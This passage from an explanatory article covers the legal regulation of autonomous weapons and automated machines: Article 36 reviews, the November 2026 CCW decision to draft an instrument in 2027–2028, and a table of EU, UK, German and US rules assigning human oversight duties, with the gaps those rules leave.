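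A review also can't replace the judgments people have to make later. Lawyers might approve Wood's anti-tank weapon only for open country without farm machinery, but someone still has to find out whether there is a combine harvester in grid square D-14 tonight. The restriction protects farmers only if the commander knows about it and follows it.

Software also makes reviews harder because reviewers must decide which updates make a weapon new. An updated target library might make the weapon safer or introduce an error, and an army at war may install one every week. Article 36 doesn't say how much change requires a fresh review. It also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a state did a review or did it well.

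### What states decided in November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group has spent years on a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American preference for "judgment" with other states' preference for "control", and "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate". The drafts list ways of exercising such control, including limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. Most of these are decisions for commanders, but designers have to make them possible. The phrase doesn't specify whose judgement is meant.

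Supporters of a treaty wanted the member states to turn this work into binding law quickly. In October 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold takes as a sign of broad support for international controls.

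The convention decides by consensus, though, so one determined opponent can block all of them. At its Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, the states agreed that the expert group would draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it will be a binding treaty or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, and it lists Israel among the opponents too. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 countries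 in favor. JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is slightly weaker than the coalition's headline.

The Russian argument has some merit, because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires people to verify their targets, whatever weapon they use. But lawyers disagree about whether a machine may do this verification, and a treaty could settle the question. A treaty could also ban some weapons outright. The Red Cross wants a ban on those that target people, partly for the moral reason that a person should decide on each killing.

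The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In August, its president and the UN Secretary-General had warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

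The result is progress in that the group now has to produce a text. But any state that dislikes the text in 2028 can block it or insist that it be voluntary, and the weapons will have had two more years to spread. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to The News International. Willing states could then agree on a treaty without a Russian or American veto, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, which probably wouldn't include the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

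### Where the rules place control

| Rule | When it applies | Where it places control |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products, under the May 2026 agreement | Both: the provider makes oversight possible, and the deployer appoints people to do it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Maker, who must give any supervisor the means to intervene |
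| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Maker, who pays for harm from defects |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Authorised company, until a user takes over or fails to do so in time |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | Since July 2021 for driverless cars | Both: maker on one side, keeper and technical supervisor on the other |
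| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 version, with an update ordered in June 2026 | Both: designers enable judgment, and commanders and operators exercise it |
| Article 36 weapons review | For states that joined the 1977 treaty | The state, whether it makes the weapon or buys it |
| UN expert group's draft | No legal force; drafting continues in 2027 and 2028 | Undecided, though it relies heavily on limits that commanders set |

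The rules in the table don't clearly assign some important duties to anyone, most often the duty to ensure that the operator has enough time to act. Several of the rules require training, a readable screen or a way to stop the machine, but only the British rule on takeovers clearly makes anyone responsible for checking that a person can use them in the seconds available. The rules also don't limit how many robots one person may supervise, so a maker can say that staffing is up to the user, who can reply that the maker never specified a number.

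Keeping an old robot safe is another problem. The Product Liability Directive can make a company pay for harm caused by a missing update, but doesn't itself oblige the company to supply updates. If the company goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left to supply them or pay. The British scheme handles this better, because a car can legally keep driving itself only while an authorised company is responsible for it.

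The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If somebody buys a care robot for an elderly parent at home, no one has a duty under Article 26 to train or support the person supervising it, though a hospital using the same robot would have that duty.

With weapons, no one is assigned the duty to confirm that the object about to be hit is a lawful target. The people who must verify targets may finish their work before the weapon finds anything. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a tank formation, and the tanks scatter before the weapon reaches them. By then the designers are no longer involved, the reviewers approved the weapon a year ago, and the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists. An operator could still look at each vehicle, if the army has kept an operator and the radio link works.
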